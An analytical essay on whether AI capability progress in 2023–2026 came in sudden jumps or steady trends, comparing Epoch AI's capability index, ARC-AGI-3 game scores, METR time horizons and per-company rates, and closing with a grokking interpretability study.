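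Those figures also depend on what counts as the earlier trend:

| Basis for the comparison | Lead at 136.6 | Lead at 133.0 |
|---|---|---|
| June record plus growth at Epoch's older rate | 10 months | 3 months |
| Epoch's fitted line for older models | 8 months | under 1 month |
| June record plus growth at the rate since GPT-4 | 24 months | 9 months |

The last row is closest to what a forecaster could have known in September 2024, because Epoch's fitted line uses models that came out later. It is also the least reliable, because it depends on GPT-4's uncertain score. Even two years is a small jump by AI Impacts' standards. The arrival of reasoning models looks like a modest step followed by much faster progress on the index, whereas it looked like a sudden, large jump on the original ARC puzzles.

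### The index while the ARC games fell

Between March and September 2026, the best scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 99.9%. If this reflected a sudden gain in general ability, the index should have risen above its trend over the same months.

GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 on the index in March. At 14 points a year, a model on trend would have scored between 165 and 166 when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Epoch AI based its trend on data from 1 September, which doesn't include Astra, so the trend can be used to test whether Astra was a jump. Epoch would expect a new record that week to fall between 162 and 171. A score of 165 would mean that Astra's success at the games came with ordinary progress elsewhere. A score above 171 would be a jump, although a score just above 171 would put Astra only about five months ahead of the trend at the newer rate.

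The models that came just before Astra do have index scores, and they had already improved greatly at the games. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. Their index scores were 155.0 and 161.6, and they came out less than six months apart, so the index rose at the usual pace of 14 points a year. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, scores at the games also rose steeply, while the index rose by about 13 points a year. Opus 5 and Sol were both about 2 points below Epoch's trend line.

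Work inside OpenAI changed at an intermediate speed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's AI agents complete real research tasks without help. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. These are large gains for seven months, but much smaller than the change in the game scores.

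The leap was therefore mostly confined to the games. This fits ARC Prize's finding that a model tends to play well once it works out a game's rules, so a moderate improvement can turn many failures into successes.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the top two scores on the index by November. A model can lead the index without beating its trend, because a rising trend regularly produces new records. A model released in mid-November would have needed a score above 174 to fall outside the expected range.

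### Progress measured in hours of work

METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit, human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines the horizon as the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR first times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then runs each model on the tasks and fits an S-shaped curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time (Epoch AI, *METR Time Horizons*). The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

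Suppose a model succeeds half the time on four-hour tasks, and its odds of success double each time the task length halves. It will then succeed on about 67% of two-hour tasks and 80% of one-hour tasks, so its 50% horizon is four hours and its 80% horizon is one hour. These horizons measure the length of the task, and the model itself may finish in minutes.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the doubling time fell from about 210 days historically to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Greenblatt had thought that much larger training runs might produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. Instead, progress was somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps.

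Opus 4.6 looked like a step. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls guessing in January that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.5 then held the record, at about five hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and more than doubled the record, and Cotra decided that the guess had been much too low.

In AI Impacts' terms, going from 5 to 12 hours would have taken almost nine months at the historical rate, so Opus 4.6 was about six months early. At the faster rate of 2025, it was about three months early. But METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end would mean there was no jump, and the high end would mean the model was almost two years early at the historical rate.

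The interval is so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. The set it introduced in January 2026 had 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had timed people on just five of those. When a model solves nearly everything in a set, the few remaining failures determine its score. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

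The same question came up that spring about Claude Mythos, which had a 16-hour horizon. Marcus pointed out that Mythos was not far from the trend on Epoch's broader index. A model that is unusually good at software can stand out on METR's chart without being unusual overall.

In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to try to restore the top of its scale. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the update, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises it. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker where success depended on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

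Because of this unevenness, AI has no single time horizon. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's chart with records of real work at two companies. At an 80% success rate, AI handled tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment for unclear or impossible requests, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's scale were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. This is partly because company researchers know their own code and finish tasks much faster than METR's testers would. METR has put that effect at up to tenfold, which leaves much of the difference unexplained.

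### Whether each company sped up once

A record for the whole industry mixes companies that improve at different times. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist has argued that each lab sped up once. If so, a line tracking the best model available from any company could appear to accelerate repeatedly as each lab sped up in turn.

Epoch's scores allow a rough check:

| Company | From | To | Points a year |
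|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2 |
| OpenAI | o1, December 2024 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 14 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 13 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 22 |

OpenAI's change came with its reasoning models and Anthropic's came about a year later, which fits nostalgebraist's argument. But the result for Anthropic depends on the choice of models. Ending the last period with Opus 5 in July instead of Fable 5 in June lowers the rate from 22 points a year to 18.

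METR had better data for its study of Anthropic because the company showed it the scores of unreleased models. It found that Anthropic's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the data included three internal models that were better than any model the public had seen.

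The choice between a slope and a step depends heavily on those few models. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see one step up at Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress. The internal models, however, lie too far above the old line to fit that reading. If the next few models stay on the steeper line, a lasting change of pace will be the better description, but if they fall back to the old slope at a higher level, the change was a step.

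The causes are also disputed. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up now comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its research. Naam replies that much of the speed-up was Anthropic catching up with its rivals, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the change. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, but that doesn't rule out other spending as a cause.

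Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR itself acknowledged that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more exceptional than it was. Outsiders can't weigh these explanations properly. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the public version, saying it could help competitors.

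Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and a bigger effort by the organisation.

A steady line at DeepMind is evidence against the idea that every leading company crossed some threshold in the same year. It doesn't contradict METR's finding about Anthropic, since the companies may have adopted AI research assistants at different times or calculate their indexes differently. One model above the line also isn't enough to tell a jump from a new slope.

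### Scales without a natural unit

All these comparisons assume that equal distances on a scale represent equal amounts of progress, but critics of the scales object that nothing guarantees this. Sailors used to rate the wind from 0 to 12 on the Beaufort scale, by its effects on sails and waves. A storm that rises by one Beaufort number every hour builds steadily on that scale, but its wind speed increases by more each hour than the hour before. Meteorologists can tell because wind speed has its own unit, whereas AI ability has no such unit to check the scales against.

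Converting one AI scale into another shows the problem. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch's index correspond to a doubling of METR's 80% horizon. A straight-line rise of 6 points a year on the index then means the horizon grows about 2.3-fold annually, and a straight-line rise of 14 points means it grows sevenfold. Both scales put the models in nearly the same order, but progress looks steady on the index and explosive on the horizon, and the models' answers don't determine which is right.

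The hours in a model's time horizon depend on both the task and the person who did it. A problem that takes a novice a week might take an expert an afternoon. If harder problems take people exponentially longer, the horizon of a model that improves by equal steps will grow exponentially. But if equal numbers of hours represented equal advances, METR's central estimates would mean that the seven hours gained between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which had reached only five hours.

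Even the apparent acceleration in 2024 could result from how the index measures ability. Researchers introduced many new benchmarks that year, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are especially strong. If the index came to depend more on these subjects, it would show faster progress even if ability across all subjects had kept growing at the same rate. METR's tasks have a similar weakness, because they range from very short to much longer, and a small improvement can make more difference on a long task. The agreement between the two measures is therefore weaker evidence of a real acceleration than it appears.

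The companies' separate histories partly test whether the scale is simply stretched above about 130 points. If it were, every company's line should steepen when it passed 130, whatever the date. OpenAI's line did, but Anthropic's hardly changed there, going from about 11 points a year before Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13 points a year over the following 15 months. Its clearest bend came more than a year later, at about 147. The early scores are uncertain, but a single stretch in the scale can't easily explain both companies' results.

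Some conclusions don't depend on the units. Models in 2026 can do things that models in 2023 could not, and almost any reasonable scale would rank the 2026 models higher. Forecasts also remain possible, since a prediction of next year's index score can be checked. But the claim that one model was twice as big an advance as another has no clear meaning without a unit.

### What scores can reveal about a qualitative leap

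The broad measures are good evidence that no sudden rise across most tests at once has equaled many years of earlier progress since 2023. The largest step on Epoch's index equaled between a few weeks and two years of progress.

They are much weaker evidence against a qualitative leap, because a new ability that mattered for only a few of the tests in an index would barely change the total.

The arrival of reasoning models is the best candidate for a leap, because developers trained them in a new way. But earlier models could reason step by step to some extent when a user told them to, so the ability had a weaker predecessor, as we would expect from Christiano's argument. Whether the newer models' reasoning is a new kind of ability or a much better version of an old one depends on what happens inside the models.

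Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a very small network to add numbers on a "clock" with 113 hours. The network soon memorised its training examples but failed on new ones. Much later in training, its accuracy on new sums rose sharply. The researchers examined its inner workings and found a general method based on trigonometry, which had been developing gradually while accuracy on new sums was still poor. The jump came at the end, as the network got rid of the memorised answers.

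That network acquired a new mechanism, so it made a qualitative leap in the sense used here, but the mechanism formed gradually. Someone who saw only the test scores would have thought the change was sudden and dated it too late. Such scores are most of the evidence outsiders have about the large commercial models.
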